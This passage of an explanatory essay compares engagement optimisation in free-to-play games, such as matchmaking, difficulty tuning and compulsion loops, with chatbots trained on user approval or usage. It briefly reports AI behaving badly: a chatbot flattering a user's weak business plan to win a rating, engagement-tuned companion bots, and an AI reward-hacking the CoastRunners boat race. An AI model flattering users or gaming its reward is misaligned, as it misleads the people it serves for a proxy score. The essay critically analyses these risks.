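# What engagement-optimised games reveal about AI trained to satisfy its users

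## What is being optimised in a game, and what in an AI assistant?

Engagement optimisation is the practice of changing a digital product, usually by experiment, so that people use it longer, come back more often or spend more money in it. Video game companies have done this for some twenty years, long enough for researchers to study the results and for governments to intervene. AI chatbots are a newer case. Their makers tune them partly on what people think of the answers, and some also tune them on how much people chat. Companies in both industries pick something they can measure about people and try to increase it, but the two industries do not measure quite the same thing. Whether games are any guide to chatbots depends first on what each industry measures.

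### Games that cost nothing to start

Game companies used to sell games up front, and what buyers did afterwards had no direct effect on income. A free-to-play game is free to start and earns its revenue from advertisements and in-game purchases. As Burelli (2022) explains in *Predicting Customer Lifetime Value in Free-to-Play Games*, this means that revenue starts only after a player joins, and it varies enormously between players. Burelli says the conversion rate (the share of players who ever buy anything) is normally well below 10%.

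Close and Lloyd, in *Lifting the Lid on Loot-Boxes*, trace the model to Asian online games. In 2004 the Japanese version of MapleStory began selling random prizes, an early form of loot box. Counterfeit copies were common in the region, and developers there found that they could give a game away and charge for things in it. Facebook games such as FarmVille adopted the idea in the late 2000s, phone games followed, and many big-budget titles now run as a "service" that earns money for years after launch.

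The free-to-play model largely dominates mobile games. People installed mobile games about 50 billion times in 2025 and paid nothing for 96% of those installs, according to Outlook Respawn's *Free-to-Play Rules*, a news report on figures from the market research company Sensor Tower. Revenue still came to $82 billion, though Sensor Tower's *State of Gaming 2026* (2026) counts only spending through Apple's and Google's stores, not advertising. The research company Newzoo puts mobile games at $113 billion out of more than $200 billion for all games, as reported in PocketGamer.biz's *Global Games revenue surpasses $200bn for the first time, mobile generates $113bn*.

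*Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games* (Ascarza, Netzer and Runge, 2025) studies a phone puzzle game in which players clear levels by matching coloured pieces. A player who fails a level loses one of five lives, and the game restores one life every half hour. From level 40 on, a "gate" every 20 levels blocks progress for five days. Players can spend coins to get a life, open a gate (for about $1) or get a booster that makes the level easier. Everyone starts with 70 coins and can buy more with real money. The designers included these obstacles partly to challenge players and partly to sell ways around them. Players who never pay still bring in revenue by watching short video advertisements between rounds.

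The developers of such a game keep releasing new levels, maps and events, often weekly, a practice the industry calls live operations.

### What the company counts

Engagement means measured use: time spent, sessions, rounds played and days logged in. Microsoft's *Metrics and terminology*, the documentation for its game-hosting service PlayFab, lists the standard measures. Daily and monthly active users are the number of different people who logged in during a day or a month. Retention is the share of players who log in again exactly N days after a starting day. In the puzzle game, 47.5% of new players came back the day after installing and 9% played on day 28. The first-day figure is well above the 2025 average of 27% across gaming apps, reported in PocketGamer.biz's *Mobile accounts for 55% of total games revenue in 2025* (2026).

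Churn is the loss of players, and it is harder to pin down than it sounds. Someone who leaves a telephone company cancels a contract, whereas a player just stops opening the game. Analysts therefore choose a cut-off; Ascarza and colleagues treat a player as gone after 30 days without play. *Understanding Player Engagement and In-Game Purchasing Behavior with Ensemble Learning* (2019) adds "purchase churn", for people who used to pay and no longer do, and describes active players who never buy as having little or no economic value. (That undersells them wherever the game carries advertising.)

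Revenue can be averaged over all users or only those who pay. Suppose 100,000 people play in a month and 3,000 buy something, spending $20 each on average. Revenue is $60,000, or $20 per paying user and 60 cents per user. The company can earn more by getting more people to pay, getting payers to spend more, or keeping players for longer. Lifetime value combines these in a forecast of the present value of all the money a player will bring in before leaving. The company can't sensibly spend more than that on advertising to attract the player.

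### The A/B test

Companies run A/B tests to find out which changes affect these numbers. They split users at random into groups, give each group a different version of the product, and compare what the groups do. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between large groups is very probably caused by the version. Runge (2025) notes in *Experimentation in Gaming* that companies can test anything from a button's colour to a whole feature.

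The puzzle company used a system that adjusted difficulty to keep players who seemed likely to quit. Of roughly 330,000 people who had passed level 20 but played fewer than 20 rounds in the past week, about 42% got easier boards and the rest played the ordinary game. The less someone had played, the easier their boards were. The smallest adjustment made pieces of the same colour 20% more likely to land together, and the adjustment for people who had played five rounds or fewer made this 100% more likely. The system recalculated the adjustments every midnight.

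Players with easier boards bought less in the current round because they needed less help. But they played more that day, came back more in the following weeks, and spent more in total. Much of the gain came from purchases, such as gates, that unlocked further levels.

The data behind this result covers 79 million rounds and includes levels, wins, moves, seconds, coins and purchases, but not whether players were glad to have played more. An easier board may well have made the game more fun, but it may also have kept people playing who had good reasons to quit. The experiment was not designed to distinguish between these effects and cannot do so.

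Runge lists user satisfaction among the things worth measuring, and warns that new features excite players merely by being new, so early numbers can be badly misleading. The remedy is to keep a small group of players on the old version for longer. Correcting short-term figures with long-term ones is an improvement, but both still measure use.

### What chatbot makers count

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce more text. Developers then train it further to make it a good assistant. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) summarises a common method. People judge sample answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to score answers by predicting those judgements, and developers use those scores to train the chatbot. Training now draws on much else, including artificial examples written to fit a developer's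 stated principles, but human feedback is still central.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the signals that shape ChatGPT cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's published rules, and whether users like them. Before a release, OpenAI runs an A/B test on a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers side by side, and usage patterns. The ratings and choices are approval signals, meaning a person's immediate judgement of an answer. The usage patterns measure engagement in the game company's sense.

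Some companion chatbots are optimised much more heavily for usage. Chai Research runs an app where people talk to characters that act as friends, mentors or figures from fiction. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes training a model to predict which replies keep the app's users talking. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user answered it at all. The chatbot drafted several replies and sent the one the model scored highest. In A/B tests, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%. The method relies on what Irvine and colleagues call a simple assumption, that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it longer and come back. Optimising for usage predates the current models. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*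 (2018) describes a companion launched in 2014 whose developers judged changes by conversation turns per session and the number of active users.

OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people got what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a good sign. It does track whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that people come back to what is useful. That inference is fair for a tool but weaker for a companion, since people also return to things they wish they could stop using.

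### Behaviour, approval, reflection and welfare

What a person does, what they approve of in the moment, what they endorse on reflection and what is good for them often coincide, but not always. For example, a player might stay up until two in the morning because an event in her game ends then, and spend $5 to finish it in time.

The company records her behaviour, which is four hours of play and a purchase. If the game asked for a rating when the prize appeared, she would sincerely give it five stars. The next morning she wishes she had gone to bed, just as she regretted the last event, and she would switch on a setting that hid such events if she were offered one. That is her reflective preference, which includes wants about her own habits. Her welfare is a separate matter. Perhaps she drives to work half asleep. But perhaps she has had a lonely year and the people she plays with are her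 closest friends, in which case the night did her good even though she disapproves of it.

Philosophers who write about AI make similar distinctions. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes between the preferences people reveal through their choices, their ideal preferences, and their interests, and treats each as a different target for an AI system. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) adds that a preference can be based on bad information or harm the person who holds it, so what people click on may not benefit them.

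There is still a decent argument for relying on behaviour, because it is observable and a company that uses it does not have to decide what people ought to want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives a counterexample. A guest at a party empties a bowl of potato chips without thinking. The host, wanting only to please, refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would have been right.

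Their model of an online platform formalises this by giving each user an impulsive self and a thoughtful self. After each item, the thoughtful self wants to continue with probability q. Otherwise it is done, and the user gains nothing from further items. With probability p, an item makes the impulsive self want another, and the user takes the next one whether or not the thoughtful self wants it. Each item also takes time, which is a loss to the user. On average, the user therefore consumes 1/(1 − q) items that she wants, followed by p/(1 − p) that she doesn't.

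Suppose, for illustration, that a wanted item is worth 1.5 and that each item, wanted or not, takes time worth 1. With q = 0.9 and p = 0.5, a visit averages eleven items, ten of them wanted, for a net gain of 4. The platform then makes a change that lengthens visits to fourteen items. If the change made the content more worthwhile, so that thirteen items are wanted, the gain rises to 5.5. If it only made the content more gripping (p = 0.8), ten are still wanted and the gain drops to 1. The platform records fourteen items either way. At p = 0.9, a visit would leave the user worse off than staying away, so the thoughtful self, which decides whether to visit at all, quits. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

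The platform in this model is already designed only to make users happy, so better intentions would not fix the problem. Users can push back, but doing so takes effort. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) considers people who linger on content they would rather not be shown, and an algorithm that learns from how long they stay. Someone who wants calm music at work but listens three times as long to livelier tracks would have to reject more than two-thirds of the livelier ones before the algorithm favoured calm music.

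Ratings of real conversations also suggest that people can approve of an answer they would reject on reflection. Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated with a thumb up or down. Conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for instance by scripting a delicate personal message word for word, drew a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share fell well below average where the transcript showed that a user had adopted a judgement or taken an action that was not really their own, often with signs of regret. It stayed above average where users had come to believe something false, presumably because they did not know. These results show only an association, because the ratings come from people who chose to give them and nobody knows how the same users would have rated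 a different answer. But the pattern is what we would expect if people often like such answers at first and change their minds once they see the consequences.

### Goodhart's law

No company can measure welfare or reflective preference directly from its server data, so it optimises a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing it cares about. Proxies are unavoidable and often fine. In the model above, longer visits would mean happier users if nothing ever hooked the impulsive self.

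A proxy tracks the real goal under ordinary conditions, but someone who searches hard for ways to raise the proxy will also find ways that do nothing for the goal. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. In its popular form, the law is that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for it. Gabriel cites an AI that researchers trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, CoastRunners. The AI circled endlessly, collecting points, and never finished the race.

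Free-to-play games and approval-trained chatbots both run this risk, but with different proxies. Suppose a user shows a chatbot a weak business plan, the chatbot calls it brilliant, and he taps thumbs-up and closes the app. A game company's measures would register almost nothing, just one short session and no purchase, while the approval signal would be about as good as it could be. Six months later, he has lost his savings and would take the rating back, but it has been in the data since the day he gave it.

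Game developers mainly optimise for what players do, while training AI on approval mainly optimises for what users like immediately. Findings about games therefore apply most directly to AI companions like Chai's, which the company also tunes on what users do. Applying them to an assistant trained on ratings needs a separate argument, because flattery can win approval without taking much of a user's time, and a game can keep someone playing for hours without flattering them.

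## How do game companies tune a game to keep people playing?

A company that wants to keep its players needs to predict who is about to quit and change something in time to stop them. It can change the board in a puzzle game, or the opponent in an online game between people, where a program called the matchmaker already decides who plays whom. Most matchmakers look for opponents of similar skill, but they can also look for the opponent most likely to keep you playing.

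### Predicting who will quit

*EOMM* (Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues, 2017) sets out the best-known version of this idea, engagement-optimised matchmaking. Most of the team worked at the game publisher Electronic Arts. The paper first reports how often players of one of the company's popular games stopped playing for a week, depending on the results of their last three matches.

| Last three results (latest last) | Share who stopped for a week |
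| --- | --- |
| Draw-loss-win, loss-loss-win, loss-draw-win or three draws | 2.6–2.7% |
| Three wins | 3.7% |
| Draw-loss-loss, loss-win-loss or loss-draw-loss | 4.6–4.7% |
| Win-win-loss | 4.9% |
| Three losses | 5.1% |

Players are most likely to quit when they have just lost. They quit less often after a win that follows a bad run than after a third win in a row.

These comparisons are between different people, though. Someone who loses three times in a row may be a beginner who was going to leave anyway. The company can still use the losses to forecast who will leave, but using that forecast to pick opponents only helps if a different result would lead the player to stay.

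The forecasts are only moderately accurate. In *EnMatch*, a 2024 paper from the Chinese game company NetEase, Wang, Liu and colleagues predicted whether players of two games would start another match within 30 minutes. Their best model was right 73% of the time in one game and 80% in the other. Given one player who stayed and one who left, it ranked them correctly 68% and 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Quit rates varied with the player's role as well as the result. After three straight losses, 8.4% of players in a team's main role quit, compared with 6.2% of those in support roles. After three wins, support players quit slightly more often than main-role players.

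### Choosing the opponent

Suppose a few hundred people are waiting for a one-on-one match. Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues treat each person as a point in a graph and draw a line between every two points. Each line carries a number, which is the chance that the first player quits after facing the second plus the chance that the second quits after facing the first. The matchmaker then pairs everyone off so that the numbers on the chosen lines add up to as little as possible. If c(i, j) is the chance that player i quits after a match against player j, it minimises

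Σ [c(i, j) + c(j, i)], summed over all the pairs it makes.

There are about 10^78 ways to pair off a hundred people, so the matchmaker can't try them all, but algorithms that find the best pairing quickly have existed since the 1960s.

To estimate c(i, j), the team assumes that an opponent affects a player's decision to quit only through the result of the match. They use a standard skill rating to estimate the chance of each result, and a churn model to estimate the chance of quitting after it. The churn model uses the player's last ten matches, the time between them, and how much the person has played over the past hours, days and weeks. It includes nothing about the coming match other than its result, so a narrow defeat and a crushing one count the same.

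A small example shows how this can differ from fair matching. Ana and Ben are strong players who have each lost their last two games. Cleo and Dan are weaker players who have each won their last two. Suppose a strong player beats a weaker one 90% of the time, equally skilled players each win half the time, and no game ends in a draw. The quitting rates come from the table above, using 2.7% for loss-loss-win.

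| | Quits after a win | Quits after a loss | Fair pairing (Ana–Ben, Cleo–Dan) | Lowest-churn pairing (Ana–Cleo, Ben–Dan) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana and Ben, each | 2.7% | 5.1% | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| Cleo and Dan, each | 3.7% | 4.9% | 4.3% | 4.8% |
| Sum over all four | | | 16.4% | 15.4% |

Ana's chance of quitting is 0.5 × 2.7 + 0.5 × 5.1 = 3.9% if she plays Ben and 0.9 × 2.7 + 0.1 × 5.1 = 2.9% if she plays Cleo. A win lowers Ana's risk by 2.4 points and Cleo's by 1.2, so the matchmaker keeps more people playing by giving Ana the likely win. Over a thousand such groups of four, about 154 people would stop for the week instead of 164. Cleo's and Dan's chances of winning drop from a half to a tenth, which makes them more likely to quit.

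Fair matching is a special case of this scheme. Suppose quitting depends only on the next result, and the risks of quitting after a win and after a loss add up to more than twice the risk after a draw. The best policy is then to produce as many draws as possible, which pairing equally skilled players is meant to do. If the two risks add up to less than twice the risk after a draw, pairing equals is the worst policy. If quitting depends only on the player's state before the match, the choice of opponent makes no difference. In the Electronic Arts game, pairing equals would not have helped much even if draws were best for keeping players, because about 20% of matches ended in a draw however far apart the players were in skill.

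To test the method, the team built a simulation from 36.9 million real matches. They filled a waiting pool, paired the players, sampled match results and departures from their models, and counted how many players would play again within eight hours. They repeated this 10,000 times for each pool size. With 500 people waiting, engagement matching kept 261.2 of them on average, fair matching 259.2, and random pairing 259.7. A version designed to lose as many players as possible still kept 258.2. Engagement matching kept between 0.3% and 0.9% more players than fair matching in pools of 200 to 500 people, but fair matching kept more in pools of 100.

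The effect is small, and the simulation favoured the method because it used the same churn model to pair players and to determine who quit. Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues argue that the gain compounds, with a 0.7% advantage per match growing to 15% after 20 matches. But about half the simulated pool stopped after each match, so almost nobody would still be playing after 20.

### Looking more than one match ahead

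The Electronic Arts method considers only the next match. *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games* (Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei, 2022, later published in *Management Science*) studies how to match players to maximise total play over time. In its simplest model, players are either strong or weak, strong players always beat weak ones, and people quit after two losses in a row. The best policy is to match as many weak players as possible who are in no danger of quitting with strong players who are one loss away from quitting.

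Figures in the paper's online appendix show why. Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei calculate that under fair matching, someone who has just won will play 5 more rounds on average, and someone who has just lost will play 3. Suppose the game instead matches a strong player who has just lost with a weak player who has just won, then returns to fair matching. The strong player is sure to win, so the number of rounds she is expected to play rises from 3 to 6. The weak player is sure to lose but doesn't quit, because it is only his first loss, and his expected number falls from 5 to 4. Together they will play 10 rounds on average instead of 8. When there are very many weak players, the best policy sometimes also matches strong players with weak ones who are about to quit, even though those weak players then leave the game.

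The team then fitted a more realistic version of the model to 5.4 million matches from the chess site Lichess, according to the INFORMS press release *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing* (2026). Compared with fair matching, the best policy increased engagement by 4% to 6%, while random pairing reduced it by roughly 2% to 6%. These figures were calculated from past matches, without a live trial. The appendix also contains a proof that the total gain from clever matching is finite however long the system runs, so the gain does not keep compounding. In the press release, Lei says that such policies can extend play "without sacrificing overall balance". This seems to conflict with the simple model, where the gain comes from deliberately unbalanced matches.

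*Match experiences affect interest* analysed 42 days of server logs from the competitive game Everybody's Marble, covering about six million matches and more than 262,000 players. It accounted for lasting differences between players and for changes that affected everyone at once. People were more likely to quit after facing much stronger opponents, and more likely to keep playing after facing a weaker opponent than an equal one. Winning many times in a row could also increase quitting, while the effect of repeated losses depended on the player's level. This is better evidence than raw churn rates, but the study was not an experiment. A company can't match every player with a weaker person, because that person would then face a stronger opponent. It can instead use bots, which are computer-controlled players that won't quit after losing.

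The results of tuning depend heavily on how long the company waits before counting a player as retained. Linxiagong, a researcher who worked on matchmaking from 2017 to 2021, recalls in *How to Properly Use AI to Optimize Game Matchmaking Systems?* (2025) finding patterns of wins and losses that raised same-day retention. Later work showed that a sudden win after a losing streak often lowered retention, perhaps because a win is a satisfying place to stop. A system that simply followed the data might therefore have prolonged losing streaks. Linxiagong calls this "rage retention" and says it inevitably ends with people quitting in anger. In the Electronic Arts table, however, players who won after two losses were among the least likely to have left a week later. The two results come from different games and different measures, which is reason to distrust a rule learned from one game over one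 time window.

Linxiagong recommends longer-term measures and a rule that sharply lowers a losing player's short-term skill rating until she wins again. Linxiagong also advises trusting the designer when retention data conflict with the designer's sense of the game.

### Changing the difficulty

Dynamic difficulty adjustment applies the same approach to people who play against the game itself. The program estimates how well a player is doing and makes the next board, race or fight easier or harder, usually without telling her. The puzzle game's easier boards were an example. Nobody else has to lose for the player to win, so the trade-off between Ana and Cleo doesn't arise.

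Making everything easy is a poor way to keep people playing, because a player who never fails soon runs out of levels. Suppose a game has 20 levels left, and a player quits after 2% of her successes and 6% of her failures. If she passes every level at the first try, she will play about 17 rounds on average before she quits or finishes. If she passes only one attempt in ten, she will play about 18. She plays longest, about 20 rounds, if she passes roughly four attempts in ten. So a company that wanted only to maximise rounds would make her fail more often than she succeeds, even though she is more likely to quit after a failure. If the game had more levels left, the success rate that maximises rounds would be higher. A designer who wanted her to enjoy herself might also include some failure, since games without any are dull, but would have no particular reason to choose the same rate.

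Developers of competitive games can also adjust difficulty for everyone at once by strengthening or weakening characters in an update. *Dynamic Balancing and Matchmaking in Competitive Live-Service Games* (Li, Qu and Xu, 2026) treats these updates and matchmaking as two parts of the same problem of keeping players engaged.

### What companies are known to use

A published method may not be in use in any game. The Electronic Arts paper reports a simulation, and the chess study a model. The clearest evidence of live use comes from NetEase, where Wang and colleagues ran their system for two weeks in a basketball game with teams of three and an online role-playing game with teams of 15. The system learns to build whole teams, and its rules can forbid matches between players too far apart in skill.

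In the basketball game, players with engagement matching played 222,880 matches, compared with about 197,000 under each of two fair-matching systems with the same share of traffic. In the role-playing game, they played 59,097, compared with about 50,700. That is 13% to 17% more play, a much larger gain than in the Electronic Arts simulation. An ordinary matching method adjusted to aim for engagement achieved most of the basketball game's increase without the new system, reaching 216,720 matches.

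The same paper has some evidence that mixing skill levels can make a game more sociable. In another three-a-side data set, winning teams with one strong and two weaker players sent 19% more chat messages than evenly skilled winning teams and gave each other 16% more upvotes. Losing mixed teams also chatted and upvoted more, but gave slightly more downvotes. So some of the extra play in NetEase's trial may have come from people having a better time, though we can't tell from the number of matches, which is what the trial measured.

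NetEase also publishes Marvel Rivals, a team shooter whose players have long suspected it of rigging their matches in this way. In August 2025 the game's official account said that it "does not use EOMM", according to PC Gamer's *Marvel Rivals reminds players it doesn't use 'EOMM'*. *Marvel Rivals Devs Respond to Controversial Matchmaking Accusations* reports that sceptical players replied with screenshots of NetEase's own paper, but that nobody has found definitive proof of such a system in the game. The paper shows that the company has done this elsewhere, but it isn't evidence that Marvel Rivals does it.

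Players can't tell from their own records whether a game is arranging their wins and losses, because streaks also happen by chance. If every match were a coin flip, about 3% of players would lose any given five matches in a row, and another 3% would win all five. In a game with a million players, about 30,000 would have a losing streak that looks deliberate.

Patents are even weaker evidence. In October 2017 the US patent office granted Activision, the publisher of the Call of Duty shooting games, a patent, filed in 2015, on matchmaking that encourages purchases. The abstract, quoted in PC Gamer's *Activision wins patent that uses matchmaking to make you want to buy*, describes matching a junior player with an expert so that the junior will want to buy the expert's items. Rock Paper Shotgun reported that the idea also included putting someone who had just bought a weapon into matches where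 it works especially well, so that the purchase feels worthwhile.

Activision said that a research team separate from its game studios had filed an exploratory patent, and that "it has not been implemented in-game" (Gwaltney 2017, *Activision Patent Encourages Microtransaction Spending Through Matchmaking*). A spokesman for Bungie, which made the Activision-published game Destiny 2, also denied using it (Kotaku Australia, *Activision Patents Matchmaking That Encourages Players To Buy Microtransactions*). No public evidence contradicts either company. The patent shows that someone at a major publisher thought about using other players as advertising and considered the idea worth patenting. Personalised offers to big spenders, by contrast, are ordinary commercial practice.

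### Activision's test of looser matching

In *An Inside Look at Matchmaking* (2024), Activision said that Call of Duty does not use how much people play when it builds a match, and that money spent plays no part "in any way, shape or form". Connection quality comes first and waiting time second, and skill is one of several other factors.

All of this can be true while Activision tunes matchmaking for engagement. The matchmaker may not use playing time to pick opponents, but Activision considers whether players come back when it decides how the matchmaker should work. It runs experiments to find out, and deliberately doesn't announce them because players who knew about a test might behave differently.

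Call of Duty matches players with others of similar skill, which many of the best players dislike because it gives them a hard match every time. In early 2024 Activision loosened this matching for half the North American players of Modern Warfare III and left it unchanged for the other half. Activision's *The Role of Skill in Matchmaking* (2024) reports that after a month, players in the looser group were less likely to return within 14 days at every skill level except the top tenth, who returned more. Quitting mid-match rose for about 80% of players and fell for the top tenth. One-sided matches became more common for everyone.

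Activision concedes that the effect on how many players return may look small but expects it to build up. Its experiment showed the weakest players leaving. Activision predicts that the next weakest will then become the bottom group and leave in turn, until even today's experts are outclassed. In an earlier trial, Activision protected only the bottom quarter of players and loosened matching for everyone else, and it still lost players within two weeks.

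This is consistent with the research in which fair matching does worse than engagement matching, because Activision only compared tighter skill matching with looser skill matching. It did not test a system that predicts how likely each player is to quit. Fair matching could easily do better than careless matching and worse than engagement matching, as the chess study also found.

The test is the best available support for the view that tuning a game for engagement can make it better. Skill matching keeps people playing partly by sparing them matches they would lose badly. In a Call of Duty game with little skill matching, players in the bottom tenth finished in the lower half of a match close to 90% of the time, and tighter matching reduced that to about 75%. Activision admits that it has no direct measure of fun, but players it surveys report less fun where quitting and one-sided matches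 are more common. The company has an interest in this conclusion, and a correlation with survey answers is not proof. Still, Activision asked players how they felt, while the Electronic Arts simulation and the chess model included no such survey.

Activision doesn't always choose the setting that most players respond to best. When it tried tighter skill matching, mid-match quitting fell for 90% of players, but the strongest had a worse time, and it dropped the change for the sake of balance. It has also declined to offer a separate mode without skill matching. Activision (2024) explained in July that its tests suggest weak and average players would avoid such a mode, leaving the experts to play each other.

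That suggests weaker players want skill matching, as well as returning more often when they have it. Their preference is a better reason to use it than the return rate alone, which can rise because people are no longer being humiliated, as Activision says happened here, or because they are too annoyed to stop, as linxiagong feared.

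## Do compulsion loops make people play more than they want to?

A company's return rate doesn't distinguish players who love a game from players who wish they could stop. Critics often blame compulsion loops for keeping reluctant players in a game. These loops are repeated cycles of action, reward and new prompt, designed so that finishing one round leads into the next.

In a phone puzzle game with lives, for example, the trigger is a lunchtime notification that the player's five lives are back. The action is playing a level, which takes her two minutes. The reward is a cleared level, some coins and occasionally a rare booster. She then invests something, perhaps by spending the coins on a virtual garden she has been building for months, which gives her more to lose if she quits. When she runs out of lives, the game starts a timer, and it sends the next notification when the timer ends.

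None of this is sinister in itself. Novelists end chapters on cliffhangers for much the same reason. But a novel ends, while the developers of a free-to-play game can keep adding levels for as long as it earns money.

### Random rewards

The reward step has the most research behind it, nearly all of it originally on animals. A reinforcement schedule is a rule for when an action earns a reward. Ratio schedules are based on the number of actions and interval schedules on the time passed, and either can be fixed or variable.

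| Schedule | When the reward comes | Example in a game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed ratio | After a set number of actions | A chest after every ten wins |
| Variable ratio | After an unpredictable number of actions | A chest after one win in ten, on average |
| Fixed interval | For the first action after a set time | A free gift every four hours |
| Variable interval | For the first action after an unpredictable time | A rare creature that appears at random times |

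Slot machines use variable-ratio schedules, which keep animals responding partly because they offer no natural point to stop. If a game gives a chest after every ten wins, a player who has just opened one is ten wins from the next, so this is a good moment to stop. If each win has a one-in-ten chance of giving a chest, the next chest is always ten wins away on average, so no moment is better for stopping than any other.

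Random rewards also make it hard to notice when the rewards have stopped. A rat whose lever has always produced food can learn from a few empty presses that something has changed. If the lever produces food one time in ten, 22 presses in a row will be empty by chance about 10% of the time. A designer's article in Game Developer describes rats and pigeons going from around 50 unrewarded taps to thousands when rewards are random. It adds that rewards for people, such as the best sword in a game, can be much more subjective than food pellets.

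Game designers have used these ideas deliberately for a long time. John Hopson of the studio Bungie popularised them with a 2001 article, *Behavioral Game Design*. He recalled in Game Developer (2012) that it was then a radical idea to say that games contained rewards at all. In 2017 Ben Lewis-Evans, a researcher at Epic Games, told a developers' conference that they cared about rewarding people on a variable schedule and getting "strongly motivated players", according to Shacknews.

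At least one study has tested this directly in a game. *(Some) Intangible Rewards Increase Gameplay Time and Persistance*, a 2017 conference poster by Sauer, Drummond and colleagues, compared fixed and variable schedules of both types with a control condition. Variable-ratio rewards doubled both the time people played and their persistence, measured by how often they restarted after failing. The difference in playing time was 1.26 standard deviations, which would normally mean that a typical player with these rewards played longer than about 90% of the control group. The other schedules had weaker effects.

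That is a large effect, and the rewards had no value outside the game. But Sauer and colleagues measured how long people played, not whether they wished they had stopped sooner. People may have played longer because random rewards are more fun. In a pilot test in *The Dynamics of Rewards and Punishments in Video Games*, people enjoyed a game with intermittent rewards significantly more than games that rewarded them every time.

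Hopson later said, also in Game Developer, that the techniques work but are not sufficient. Some developers assumed a reward structure could replace fun, and their games generally lost out to games that had both. Hopson thought many critics also overestimated how powerful the techniques were.

### Streaks, timers, events and near misses

There is less evidence that other common features of compulsion loops make people play more than they want to. A streak counts the days in a row that a person has played and resets to zero if they miss one. The usual explanation for why streaks keep people playing is loss aversion, the finding that people tend to mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining it. A player with a 60-day streak can feel they have a lot to lose, even if the streak earns them nothing. Limited-time events work similarly, because a prize that disappears on Sunday makes skipping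 the weekend feel like a loss.

Linehan, Kirman and Roche argue that principles behavioural psychologists have known for decades can explain points, badges, leaderboards and time limits. They may well be right, but explaining why a feature should work doesn't test whether it does. Companies have presumably tested streaks and events on their own players many times, but they have published little.

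Energy timers are an odd case because they stop people playing. In one puzzle game, a player who runs out of lives must wait two and a half hours for a full set. The wait gives her a reason to come back several times a day, and it lets the company sell her extra lives. The timer could easily make her play more often but for less time in total.

The idea of a near miss comes from gambling, where a slot machine shows two matching symbols and just misses the third. In a 2017 study, Larche, Musielak and Dixon had 60 keen Candy Crush players play for half an hour. Players were more frustrated when they narrowly failed a level than when they failed it badly, and they felt a stronger urge to continue than after any other result, including a win. An urge reported during a session is weaker evidence than extra hours of play, but the study does suggest that people can be frustrated and still want another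 go.

### Wanting without liking

Players sometimes describe wanting one more round of a game they have stopped enjoying. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews an explanation from addiction research. Wanting a reward and liking it depend on partly separate brain systems, so one can grow without the other.

The brain chemical dopamine seems to make animals pursue rewards rather than enjoy them, although researchers once thought it produced pleasure. Berridge and colleagues tested its role in rats, which lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. They destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions. The rats no longer ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, but they still licked their lips when researchers put sugar solution in their mouths. Stimulating the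 dopamine system made rats work harder for food without appearing to like it more.

Robinson and Berridge write "wanting" in quotation marks to distinguish this pull, which a cue can set off in an instant, from what a person deliberately wants. They theorise that repeated drug use makes the dopamine system of vulnerable people overreact to drug cues, sometimes for years, while their enjoyment of the drug stays the same or falls. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol disorder wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. So a game's pull may outgrow the pleasure it gives, even for a player who still enjoys it.

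The theory suggests another reason random rewards hold attention. Rats find a cue that predicts food half the time more attractive than one that predicts it every time, even though the uncertain cue is less useful to them.

How much of this applies to games is uncertain, because Robinson and Berridge developed the theory to explain drug addiction. They now think it also covers some behavioural addictions, and the best evidence comes from patients with Parkinson's disease. Up to 45% of those on drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, and in some patients these become compulsive gambling, shopping or internet use. An overstimulated dopamine system can evidently make people intensely want to do ordinary things.

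*Gaming disorder in the ICD-11* (Musetti, Floros and colleagues, 2025) reports that most brain studies find similarities between people who have lost control of their gaming and people with gambling or drug problems. In one study, images of games activated a brain region in disordered players but not in other people, even when those people had played for a long time. This suggests that playing a lot isn't enough to produce this response. The study can't show that games caused it, because the disordered players may have been different to begin with.

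Robinson and Berridge also stress that most people who take drugs never reach this state. Even with heroin, only 25–40% of people who try it become addicted. It would be surprising if a puzzle game addicted a larger share of its players, so the theory is a better guide to a vulnerable minority than to everyone who plays later into the night than they meant to.

They don't think even severe addiction removes choice. An addicted person can resist an urge many times, but few can resist every time. Repeated prompts therefore matter even when each one is weak. A player who receives ten notifications a day and ignores 95% of them will give in at least once on about 40% of days.

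### When more play is worse for the player

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, an impulsive self sometimes overrules a thoughtful one. We can use this model to identify when extra play is bad for the player. As before, p is the chance that an item, such as a level, makes the impulsive self take another, and q is the chance that the thoughtful self still wants more.

The model depends on several assumptions, which Kleinberg and colleagues state openly:

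- The impulsive self reacts only to the item in front of it. The thoughtful self looks ahead, expects to be overruled, and decides on that basis whether to start at all.
- The items don't become more or less gripping during a visit.
- The player can judge accurately how much good a visit will do her on average.
- Past play doesn't change her appetite for more, so there is no tolerance or withdrawal. For this reason they call p "moreishness", as with potato chips, and not addictiveness.
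- What the thoughtful self wants is what the person really wants.

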